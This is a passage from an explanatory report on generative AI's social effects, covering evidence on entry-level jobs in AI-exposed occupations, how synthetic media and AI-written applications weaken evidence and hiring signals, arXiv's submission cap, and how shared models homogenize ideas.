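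Comparing age groups within an occupation helps to separate AI's effect on employment from other causes. A drop in demand for software should reduce employment for programmers aged 24 and 44 alike, whereas AI that does beginners' tasks should mostly affect the younger group. The comparison is imperfect because any slowdown in hiring also hurts people looking for their first job the most.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

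The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University released in August 2025 and revised a year later. They use records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for about one in six American workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes regular figures from the same source. It follows a fixed set of 25,000 firms over five years, so that firms joining or leaving ADP do not distort the trend. In November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, these firms employed 4.6 million people whose occupation the researchers could identify. The lab ranks more than 730 occupations by exposure and divides them into five groups. From then until April 2026, employment in the top and bottom groups changed at these annual rates:

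| Age of workers | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +1.1% | +2.0% |
| 22 to 25 | −3.8% | +2.0% |

The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* uses data through June 2026 and shows the same pattern. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen find no economy-wide displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in AI-exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in less exposed ones. They find no such shortfall among experienced workers.

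The 19% is the gap between young people's employment in more and less exposed occupations, not a fall in employment. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the researchers' summary of the revision, reports that young people's employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. If both started at 100, they are now at 89 and 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Some of that growth may itself be a side effect, because a young woman who fails to get a programming job and becomes a home health aide widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in the more exposed occupations and raising it in the less exposed ones.

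Workers aged 22 to 25 also held only 7.4% of the jobs in the Stanford lab's sample. Even an 11% fall in employment across the whole age group would have reduced total employment by less than 1%, so large losses among these workers can easily be missed in national totals.

The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and less from departures. It was 15% in the data to July 2025 and has widened steadily since. The declines are largest where people use AI to automate tasks. Where they mostly use it to complement their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at reproducing the codified knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what beginners know, but not the tacit knowledge that people pick up through practice.

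The researchers call these findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect, partly because exposed jobs tend to go to graduates. The gap shrinks when they account for schooling, so part of it may come from a weak market for graduates generally. Some of the divergence also began before AI was in wide use. In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) had reported that exposure did not meaningfully predict young people's employment in earlier years, so the revision is more cautious on this point. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Most of the difference is in education, health care and public administration, and part of it reflects recent changes to how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

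If young programmers happened to work mostly for companies that were cutting back for other reasons, their employment would fall even if AI had no effect. The 2025 version of the study addressed this by comparing workers more and less exposed to AI at the same firm in the same months, and it still found a relative decline of 16%. After improvements to the data, these estimates still point to a decline but depend more on how the researchers choose to run the analysis, which weakens what had been one of the study's best answers to sceptics.

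Other researchers have found similar patterns with different data. According to the Stanford lab's literature review, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at American firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not, while senior employment barely changed. Tucker, using US government records, found that hiring of young people fell in exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release, although some of those trends may have started earlier. Researchers have also found similar effects on hiring in Britain, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

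### Graduates, firms and Danish registers

If AI were making it harder for graduates to find first jobs, one might expect their unemployment rate to surge. Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment company BlackRock, worried that the class of 2026 could face the highest rate in years. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for such a surge in the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. Unemployment in this group is normally nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, as new graduates start looking for work, so a fair test compares summer rates with those of previous summers.

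The unemployment rate for young graduates did not spike in summer 2026, and it did not rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without a degree. The official rate leaves out people who want a job but have not looked for one in the past four weeks, so Fairlie and Wu also counted these "sidelined unemployed". The rate is nearly two percentage points higher with them included, but it still did not increase significantly in 2026.

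This is good evidence against a sudden collapse. It is weaker evidence against a modest decline, because recent graduates are a small part of the survey and a small change in their unemployment could be lost in sampling noise. The average also combines very different fields. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports on data suggesting that computer science graduates faced a job market as hard as one in a major recession. That could happen without changing the graduate average much. The whole information sector, which includes much of the technology industry, employs only 2.3% of young graduates, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*.

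In a survey described in *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), the US Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3% said AI had increased employment, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% said it had made no difference. The answers were much the same two years earlier, and weighting firms by their number of employees hardly changes the results.

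Among firms that used AI, 44% told the bureau that it enhanced work an employee already did, 10% that it performed a task an employee used to do, and 11% that it introduced a task nobody had done before. Among firms where AI had taken over some employees' tasks, the share reporting that it had taken over "a large number" rose from 2.4% to 7.1%. That is fast growth from a very small base, since only about a fifth of firms used AI and about a tenth of those reported any such takeover. Tabarrok fairly reads the survey as showing that nearly all firms using AI have yet to see an effect on total employment. But the survey cannot rule out the Stanford pattern, because a firm that hires two experienced analysts instead of three beginners and a firm that lets one fewer person leave can both truthfully answer "no change".

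In France, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in other occupations since the end of 2022, according to *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026). The paper also found that contract terminations have fallen, and that total employment at firms that report using AI intensively has not changed significantly compared with other firms. Genre and Parpais surveyed some 7,000 French firms in early 2026 and found that two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees already used generative AI. These firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

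The most precise evidence of little effect comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard linked large surveys of chatbot use to government records of pay and hours. They then compared changes among adopters with changes among similar people or workplaces that did not adopt, a method called difference-in-differences. In the 2026 version of their paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, they estimate effects of almost exactly zero on earnings and hours, and rule out effects larger than 2%. Employers had reorganised tasks and created new ones, such as checking AI output. Some adopters had moved into better-paid occupations, but too few to raise average earnings.

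These estimates cover only the first two years after ChatGPT's release, to around the end of 2024. Models have improved a great deal since then, and much of the American gap opened later. Humlum and Vestergaard warn that headline figures on jobs and wages don't capture a transformation already under way. They also found the American age pattern in Denmark, with young people losing ground in exposed occupations. But the pattern was no stronger at firms that encouraged the use of AI than at firms that did not, which weakens the case that AI explains it.

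### How hiring can fall while unemployment stays flat

Suppose 20 people leave a company of 100 in a normal year, and it replaces them all. If the job market weakens and only 14 risk leaving, the company hires six fewer people without shrinking or laying anyone off. Across an economy, this produces what Goldman Sachs calls a "low-hire, low-fire" market, as quoted in Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026). The Upjohn Institute's *New Hires Quality Index continues to climb* (2026) reports that US hiring rates in June 2026 were 8% below their pre-pandemic level.

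The six people who missed out won't necessarily become unemployed. They may stay in education, or take a job in an occupation where employers are still hiring. A graduate who hoped to write software and now makes coffee counts as employed in every official measure, and in the broader one that Fairlie and Wu built. Researchers would have to follow her occupation and pay for years to see her loss. The unemployment rate can therefore stay flat, as Fairlie and Wu found, while the gap in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* widens, because that gap measures which jobs young people have rather than whether they have one.

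Pay has changed less than hiring. The revised American study finds little change in base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares, and the Danish one finds none in earnings. Firms may be reluctant to cut wages even when they want fewer beginners. In the model by Asriyan and colleagues, automating junior tasks causes harm by lowering junior pay, but there is little sign of that so far. Capital's share of US income has been rising for a long time, so its continued rise is weak evidence about AI in particular, although the Stanford lab counts it as strong evidence of a transformation driven by AI.

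### What the headline numbers count

Three figures from late 2026 circulate widely, and each measures something different.

In November the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* with the group RAISE US. Its central estimate, as reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), is that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if employment had stayed on its 2005–19 path (about 31.9 million instead of 33.4 million). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 or so are jobs that the earlier trend predicted but that were never created. The researchers say that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired, and they caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom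 may explain part of the gap.

An estimate of missing jobs depends heavily on the path employment is assumed to have taken otherwise. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, Burning Glass's chief economist, rightly argues for a comparison with a world in which generative AI had never arrived, but nobody can observe that world. The three million in his title is twice the November report's figure. The report's figures on job adverts don't depend on an assumed path, and they are more modest. In industries where AI use is widespread, entry-level jobs' share of postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026. The share was almost unchanged in the economy as a whole.

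Call centres are a better place to look for AI's effects, because chatbots do much of the same work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year on year for eight straight quarters, after not falling in any of the previous 62. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to grow in step with other office and administrative employment. Since ChatGPT's release, it has stalled or shrunk while the other employment has kept growing, which makes a general slump an unlikely explanation. Revelio Labs also found that only 10.8% of workers who moved from call centres to other jobs went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for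 lower pay.

In the Philippines, one of the industry's largest centres, employment is reported to be growing. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) cites the local trade association, which says contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million. This figure and Revelio Labs' can both be right, because Revelio Labs measures the whole world, where the decline began in rich countries, and the Philippine total includes other outsourced office work. The columnist J.C. Punongbayan points out that a growing industry can still lose jobs to AI, since hiring might have been faster without it.

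Goldman Sachs's figure is the narrowest. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank counts 208,000 American layoffs blamed on AI, against 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres. The layoffs date back to May 2023, and only about 1,200 came in October 2026, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). Over the whole period, the layoffs average about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off well over a million people a month.

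This count relies on what companies say, and they may cite AI because it sounds better to investors than weak sales. Economists at the French Treasury note that firms sometimes use AI as cover for other reasons for redundancies. The count can also be too low, because companies may automate or leave vacancies unfilled without announcing it. The construction jobs do not make up for the losses of people displaced elsewhere, who are mostly in different occupations. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that Goldman found people displaced from exposed jobs take about five weeks longer to find new work, with workers aged 35 and over faring worst. Experienced workers are less likely than beginners to lose out, but they can lose more when they do.

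### Which rival explanations survive

Hiring is weak across the whole economy, and especially weak for young people in occupations exposed to AI. Much of the disagreement about AI's effect on employment comes from trying to attribute both patterns to AI.

Higher interest rates explain the general weakness well. Central banks raised them sharply in 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, making it expensive for every employer to borrow to expand. Researchers writing in ProMarket studied records on Sweden's entire population and 4.6 million job adverts. They attributed the overall decline in demand for workers to monetary policy, but also found that AI is changing who gets hired. Interest rates explain much less of the difference between young and older workers in the same occupation. In the United States, that gap persists when the Stanford researchers control for how sensitive occupations are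 to rates, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked.

The correction after pandemic overhiring is a strong explanation for the fall in white-collar jobs. Technology and professional firms hired very fast in 2021 and 2022, then found they had too many people. Axios observed in *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) that these sectors began shedding jobs long before AI threatened most of them. A good part of the 1.5 million missing jobs may therefore have little to do with AI. This explanation is less convincing for young workers. By November 2022, those in jobs exposed to AI had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position, and they have since fallen below it. Excluding technology firms and computer occupations does not remove the gap.

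The Economic Policy Institute offers a simpler explanation: young graduates are struggling because employers everywhere are hiring less and workers are staying in their jobs. This must be part of the explanation, since people looking for a first job depend entirely on new hiring. But employment of young Americans in occupations less exposed to AI grew by about 10% over the same period, which a general hiring slowdown would not explain.

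Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Many jobs exposed to AI are office jobs that people can do from home, and beginners may be harder to train when nobody sits beside them. Axios (2026) reported in June on two papers that attribute young people's difficulties to remote work. The Stanford lab's review describes a study by Lambert and Schindler in which remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring in exposed jobs. When Fairlie and Wu looked at occupations separately, they also found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was higher where remote work was more available. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, however, control for remote work and still find a gap. Because most exposed jobs can also be done remotely, each result depends on the few occupations that are exposed but not remote, or remote but not exposed. The timing somewhat favours AI as the explanation,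 since firms moved to remote work mostly in 2020 and 2021 and it is not obvious why its effects on beginners should have kept growing into 2026.

The best way to test whether AI is reducing junior employment is to compare firms that adopted it with similar firms that did not. So far the results conflict. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found the decline in junior jobs at adopting firms in the United States, while Humlum and Vestergaard found no such link in Denmark. Both comparisons are imperfect because employees use chatbots without telling their managers, and firms that have not yet adopted AI may hire less in anticipation of adopting it.

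Entry-level hiring appears to have fallen in occupations exposed to AI, and AI is probably responsible for some of the decline, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. Interest rates and the pandemic explain more of the overall weakness in white-collar work than AI does, at least up to mid-2026.

The economy's continued growth may also partly explain the absence of mass layoffs. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, when they have to cut costs anyway. If they do so again, the next recession will be a much harder test than the years economists have been able to study.

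## How realistic media and fluent text weaken evidence

AI can change who gets hired without replacing anyone, because it changes what employers can learn from an application. A cover letter closely tailored to the job used to help employers distinguish between applicants, because writing one took time and many applicants didn't do it. Similarly, a video of a flooded street was credible evidence of a flood because a convincing fake took money and skill to make, so people seldom made one.

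A job applicant can ask a chatbot to improve her letter, and a teacher can generate flood footage for a geography lesson, without deceiving anyone. But as such letters and clips become common, employers and viewers learn less from all letters and clips, including those made without AI. This loss is an externality that falls on witnesses whose genuine videos people now doubt more, and on careful applicants whose letters no longer stand out.

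### When synthetic clips become common

Suppose viewers judge 80% of authentic clips to be real, but also 50% of synthetic ones. If 10 of every 1,000 clips are synthetic, viewers accept 792 authentic clips and 5 synthetic ones, so a clip they judge real is authentic 99.4% of the time (792 out of 797). If 300 are synthetic, they accept 560 authentic clips and 150 synthetic ones, and the figure falls to 78.9%. In general, when a share s of clips is synthetic, Bayes' rule gives

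P(authentic | judged real) = 0.8(1 − s) / (0.8(1 − s) + 0.5s)

| Share of clips that are synthetic | Chance that a clip judged real is authentic | Chance that a clip judged fake is authentic |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.4% | 97.5% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 78.3% |
| 30% | 78.9% | 48.3% |

In this example, viewers are just as perceptive when 30% of clips are synthetic as when 1% are, and nobody means to fool them. A viewer who calls a clip fake is nearly always wrong when synthetic clips are rare, but she is right slightly more often than not when they reach 30%. She should therefore become more doubtful as synthetic clips spread, but she still learns less from the same footage than she used to.

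Shares well above 1% already occur in some places. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) cites a June 2025 audit in which about a quarter of the top search results for common hashtags on Instagram and TikTok contained AI-generated content, whether or not it was convincing. For their own audit, the researchers examined 400 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, found mostly with search terms such as "flood" and "war", and identified 43 (11%) as deepfakes. They used the EU's definition, which covers generated or manipulated content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A clip can meet this definition even if nobody intended to deceive. The sample is small and is weak evidence about the platforms as a whole, and the researchers may also have missed the most convincing fakes.

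### How well people tell the difference

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 short silent clips, half of them real, and asked which were AI-generated. Participants scored 60%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They spotted 79% of the clips that animated a still picture, but only 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 had generated from a written description. They judged the other 57% of the Veo clips to be real, not far below the 64% for real footage. At those two rates, if 30% of clips are synthetic, a viewer's verdict of "real" raises the chance that a clip is authentic only from 70% to 72%.

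The participants knew that some clips were fake and could replay each one as often as they liked, which few people do while scrolling. But the researchers had picked the best of several generated clips and removed the sound. Sound may not help much, since Sarfraz and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrington, Cooper and Farid in which listeners mistook an AI copy of a voice for the real speaker about 80% of the time.

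Results for other media are similar. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a paper on synthetic evidence in legal cases, describes a large cross-country study in which people often did no better than chance with images, audio and text. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) cites an experiment in which people recognised real videos more often than deepfakes and tended to answer "real", the same asymmetry as in the worked example. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) hypothesises that people remember their correct guesses but don't notice when an image fools them.

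Training and working in groups seem to help people detect synthetic media. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) reviews an experiment in which three kinds of training each made people better at spotting synthetic faces, and another in which crowds improved when they could see a detection program's output. As the paper's title implies, the advantage of working together may not last as generators improve.

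### Whether people stop believing genuine material

In the experiment by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers mistook real nature footage for AI about half the time. But on average they called slightly more than half of all the clips real, which does not support the researchers' conclusion that people are generally biased towards assuming videos are synthetic. Viewers were overly suspicious mainly of landscapes.

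Better evidence comes from an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, described in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). They showed people Airbnb profiles, all written by humans, and presented some as AI-written. This lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. People apparently became wary when they had to wonder whether a human or an AI had written a profile, but did not mind AI writing as such.

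Warnings about deepfakes and misinformation can also make people doubt genuine material. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reviews two studies in which warnings about deepfakes made people more sceptical of the videos they then watched, real or fake, because they could not tell the difference. In another study it cites, three strategies against misinformation reduced belief in false stories but also made people more suspicious of true ones. These were all brief experiments, so they are weak evidence of how years of seeing synthetic content affect trust.

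Scepticism helps only if it is selective. Suppose 30% of clips are synthetic, and viewers accept 80% of authentic clips and 50% of synthetic ones. A clip they judge real is authentic 79% of the time. If training cuts their acceptance of synthetic clips to 30% without changing how they judge authentic ones, that figure rises to 86%. But if training makes them warier of everything, so that they accept 48% of authentic clips and 30% of synthetic ones, the figure remains 79% and they reject more than half of all genuine footage. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) therefore tests each kind of training on real images as well as generated ones.

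### Labels and provenance records

Labels can identify AI-generated media that viewers would not recognise, but they can also mislead viewers about whether the accompanying claims are true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked 1,354 people to rate the truth of news posts that paired true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. Labelling the AI images reduced belief in both the true and false claims they illustrated, and increased belief in false claims shown with human-made images. Participants were treating the label as a judgment of the claim, although it only indicated how the image was made.

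The first of these side effects resembles the "implied truth effect" already found with fact-checking labels, in which a warning on some items makes the rest look more credible. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, it persists even when participants know the labelling policy. The second penalises honesty, because if a charity labels its illustration of a real famine as AI-generated, readers may become less sure that the famine is real. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), an experiment on a representative sample of British adults, likewise found that readers thought an article less accurate when it carried an AI label, though the label had little other effect.

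Many deepfakes also go unlabelled. Rijsbosch and colleagues found 43 deepfakes with their risk-related search terms, and only 14 had a platform's AI label. Excluding those 14 leaves 386 posts, 29 of which are deepfakes, so the share falls only from 11% to 7.5%. A viewer who assumes that every unlabelled post is genuine could easily end up worse informed than if there had been no labels.

Platforms could label more content if files carried reliable records of their origin. Several large platforms have adopted the main standard for these records, which comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or generator that supports the standard attaches a cryptographically signed record of the tool used, the author and later edits, but a screenshot does not preserve this record. Developers can instead embed watermarks in the pixels. Detection programs look for traces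 that generators leave behind, but they perform poorly on output from models that were not in their training data.

In August and September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded the output of ten popular generators to social media platforms, with standard provenance signals intact. The platforms labelled 61% of these uploads and often stripped out the signals afterwards. The EU had just begun requiring developers to put machine-readable marks on AI output, with a four-month grace period for systems already on the market, so results may improve as the rules take hold. A separate rule requires visible disclosure of deepfakes, but it exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, who may post much of what appears on social media.

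Provenance records may be more useful for proving that footage is authentic than for identifying fakes. A valid signature from a camera is hard to forge, so it gives viewers a reason to trust footage, as the difficulty of faking it once did. But signatures don't help people without such a camera, and may hurt them. Suppose 30% of clips are synthetic, half of the authentic ones carry a signature and none of the synthetic ones do. Every signed clip is then authentic, but an unsigned clip has only a 54% chance of being authentic before anyone examines it, compared with 70% if no clips were signed. A bystander who films a police beating on an old phone would therefore be less likely to be believed.

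### The liar's dividend

A politician filmed taking a bribe can claim that the video is fake. Researchers call the benefit of this excuse the "liar's dividend". How well the excuse works depends partly on how common synthetic video is. Suppose people always deny a fake video that incriminates them, and deny a real one half the time. If 1% of clips are synthetic, a denial lowers the chance that a clip judged real is authentic from 99.4% to 98.8%, so hardly anyone should believe the politician. If 30% are synthetic, a denial lowers that chance from 79% to 65%.

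The politician lies deliberately but does not need an AI system to do it, so this is not misuse of AI in the usual sense. Thousands of honest users have made his lie easier to tell by making synthetic video ordinary, and malicious fakes help him too.

Many people don't weigh evidence as coolly as this kind of arithmetic assumes. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on a tweet about General al-Burhan, Sudan's military leader, which contained a recording that investigators found to be AI-generated. Only 10.3% of the comments mentioned the use of AI, while 37% expressed distrust of the source. Some commenters accepted the recording but disputed the caption. People mostly judged the post by whether it fitted their politics. If that is typical, falsely calling a recording a deepfake may do more to give a politician's supporters a respectable reason for what they already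 wanted to believe than to persuade the undecided. However, comments on one tweet during a civil war are weak evidence that people generally respond this way.

### Job applications

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how effort can be informative even when it produces nothing useful. If able workers find it easier to do something difficult, such as earning a degree, employers can infer ability from seeing that someone has done it. A tailored job application can work the same way, but not once chatbots let everyone tailor applications without effort.

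Galdin and Silbert studied this in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) using data from Freelancer.com, where employers post small one-off tasks and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 fixed-price coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model grade proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each one engaged with the job, and took points away from proposals copied from earlier ones. They measured effort as the time between when a worker first opened the job post and when they applied, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

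In that earlier period, a proposal one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting her price by $26, on jobs that paid between $30 and $250. Employers had good reason to favor better proposals, because workers who spent longer on them tailored them more closely and, once hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced a tool that wrote proposals with one click. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. By the spring of 2024, a proposal one standard deviation better was worth only about $15 to employers, and scores no longer predicted how well the worker would do the job. Among proposals written with the tool, those that had taken more time scored lower. Time spent still predicted good work, but employers cannot see it. Scores lost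 their predictive value even though they varied more than before, so whether AI makes writing more alike is a separate question.

To estimate the effect on who gets hired, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from written proposals. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. With less information, employers chose more by price, and able workers tended to have higher costs. Average pay fell by 5%. Employers were about as well off as before, since they paid less for worse work, and the total gain to workers and employers fell by 1%.

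These hiring effects come from a simulation, and nobody has observed them. The simulation assumes that proposals are worthless, while real employers in 2024 still gave them some weight. It also holds the rest of the market fixed, although AI may well have changed the work itself. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) also studied Freelancer.com and found that cover letters became less informative, but they found no evidence that overall matching rates or wages had changed. The two papers are easier to reconcile on hiring than on wages, because the number of people hired can stay the same even if the wrong people get the jobs.

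Cui and colleagues point out that employers on the platform had other signals to use. In Galdin and Silbert's data, employers came to value a one-standard-deviation better reputation score as much as a $46 price cut, up from $28. Reputation is harder to fake than a proposal, but it may be a poor replacement. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything employers could see about a worker apart from the proposal accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ability. Relying on reputation also favours workers who already have a record. More than 80% of the workers who applied after ChatGPT's release had never won a job on the site, and a good proposal had been one of the few ways they could stand out.

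Clients on Upwork, a rival platform, seem to have given price more weight. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, found that in the job categories most exposed to AI, hourly rates became more important in predicting whom clients wanted after ChatGPT's release, while the skills and experience in workers' profiles became less important. That fits Galdin and Silbert's simulation, but clients may also care less about a worker's skill when AI can do more of the job.

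### When cheaper writing helps

A chatbot should help a good programmer who writes clumsy English, and also an employer who would otherwise have overlooked her. In the model in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026), AI makes applications more informative if it improves experts' writing much more than other people's, and less informative if it helps everyone about equally or lets novices sound like experts.

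In 2023, Cowgill and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT makes expertise harder to judge. They had 343 people write job applications or pitches for new businesses, both in a field they had worked in and in one they had not, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing tried to tell which writers had real expertise. On average, ChatGPT increased these evaluators' errors by 4% to 9% and made them more willing to pay for outside information such as a background check. But it made them more accurate when the writers were from non-English-speaking countries. The researchers suggest that experts in this group knew their field's English vocabulary and so could get more out of ChatGPT than novices could.

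Better writing does not always help applicants. In two field experiments, *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved weaker applicants' cover letters the most but did not win them more interviews, because the improvements were in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they put more value on good letters that people had written themselves. Before ChatGPT, employers on Freelancer.com paid more for workers who showed that they understood the job, but Galdin and Silbert could not detect any extra willingness to pay for more generic qualities such as correct English and a professional tone.

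### The arXiv cap

Scientists face a similar problem with papers. arXiv is a free online archive where researchers post work before journals review it. Volunteer moderators check that each submission meets basic standards, but for most of the archive's history, much of the filtering came from the effort it took to write a paper. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explains on arXiv's behalf that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce papers, so moderators only had to restrain the few people who went well above it.

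Monthly submissions to arXiv took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and that month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. arXiv lets authors use AI if they disclose it and the research is good enough. But it reported a rise in "thin papers of narrow scope", single studies split into several papers, and dense AI-written papers, according to Gault (2026). Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small proportion of authors send in many low-quality papers and take up much of the moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers can wait for days or weeks. Authors can cause this delay without meaning to deceive anyone, by submitting everything that AI has made easy to write.

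arXiv had already tried other filters. It stopped accepting most review articles and position papers in computer science, required new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop. On October 1, 2026, it limited everyone to two submissions a month and three under consideration at once. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

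Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has one more day than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. One month is too short to judge the policy. A cap might not reduce the total anyway, since it does not affect the many researchers who submit a paper or two a year. It also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects co-authors in large collaborations to avoid it by taking turns submitting.

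Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the amount of science on record to the time volunteers can spare. Avasthi argues that AI now lets a researcher get from a question to a result in days without making the work less scientific. Some of the extra 20,000 papers a month are surely good, though arXiv has not said how many. Better reviewing would separate them from the weak ones, but it requires expert attention, which is scarce. Rejected papers count towards the limit, so the cap does make authors think about which two papers to send. Unlike the effort of writing, however, the cap most restricts whoever has the most papers ready, whether or not those papers are good.

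## How shared AI models narrow ideas and expression

If scientists, novelists and students all take suggestions from similar chatbots, they may produce more and better work that is also more alike. Researchers call this homogenization, a fall in the variety of ideas, expression or decisions across a population. It can happen even if every chatbot gives every user a good answer.

### Counting ideas

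Imagine asking 100 people how to reduce traffic in their town. The number of different answers is a poor measure of variety, because an idea that one person mentions counts as much as an idea that 70 people mention. Ecologists face the same problem when they count species, and they solve it with an "effective number". If p is the share of people who give each idea, the effective number of ideas is

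1 / Σp²

The sum Σp² is the chance that two randomly chosen answers match. With ten equally popular ideas, the sum is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and the effective number is 10. If 70% of people suggest a congestion charge and the rest spread evenly over the other nine ideas, the sum is 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.5, and the effective number is 2. People still suggest all ten ideas, but with only as much variety as if they were split evenly between two. Each person may have given a good answer, and if the congestion charge is the best of the ten, the average answer may have improved.

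AI can also make each person's work more varied while making the population's work less varied. Suppose each resident of a town used to think of two ideas that few neighbours shared. If a chatbot now gives everyone the same five, each resident has more ideas, but the town has fewer distinct ones. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, hypothesised that AI would have both effects. An experiment in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* fits the hypothesis. Stories combined 3.55 genres on average when AI did the least creative work and 4.07 when it did the most. But as AI did more, the group as a whole wrote fewer stories from personal experience and more fantasy, crime and science fiction.

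### Why chatbots give similar answers

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that this training favours common phrases and ideas over unusual ones. But prediction alone should not narrow answers much, because a model that matched its training data exactly would give rare answers as often as people do.

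There is better evidence that a model's answers become less varied in later training, when developers teach it to follow instructions and give answers people like. If 55% of raters prefer one answer and 45% prefer another, a model gets the best average rating by always giving the first.

Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) compared eight families of openly available models before and after this later training in *Narrowing the Horizon*. They asked each model for the best way to deal with climate change, using 64 wordings 50 times each, and sorted the answers into 48 topics. The later training made answers less varied, and larger models' answers were less varied still. The odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times higher for large models with the later training than for small models without it. (If 10% of answers had mentioned it before, that would mean about 83% afterwards.)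 Social and political approaches and alternative economic systems became rarer. In answers about poverty and homelessness, the later training made universal basic income more common and reforms to renting and pensions less common.

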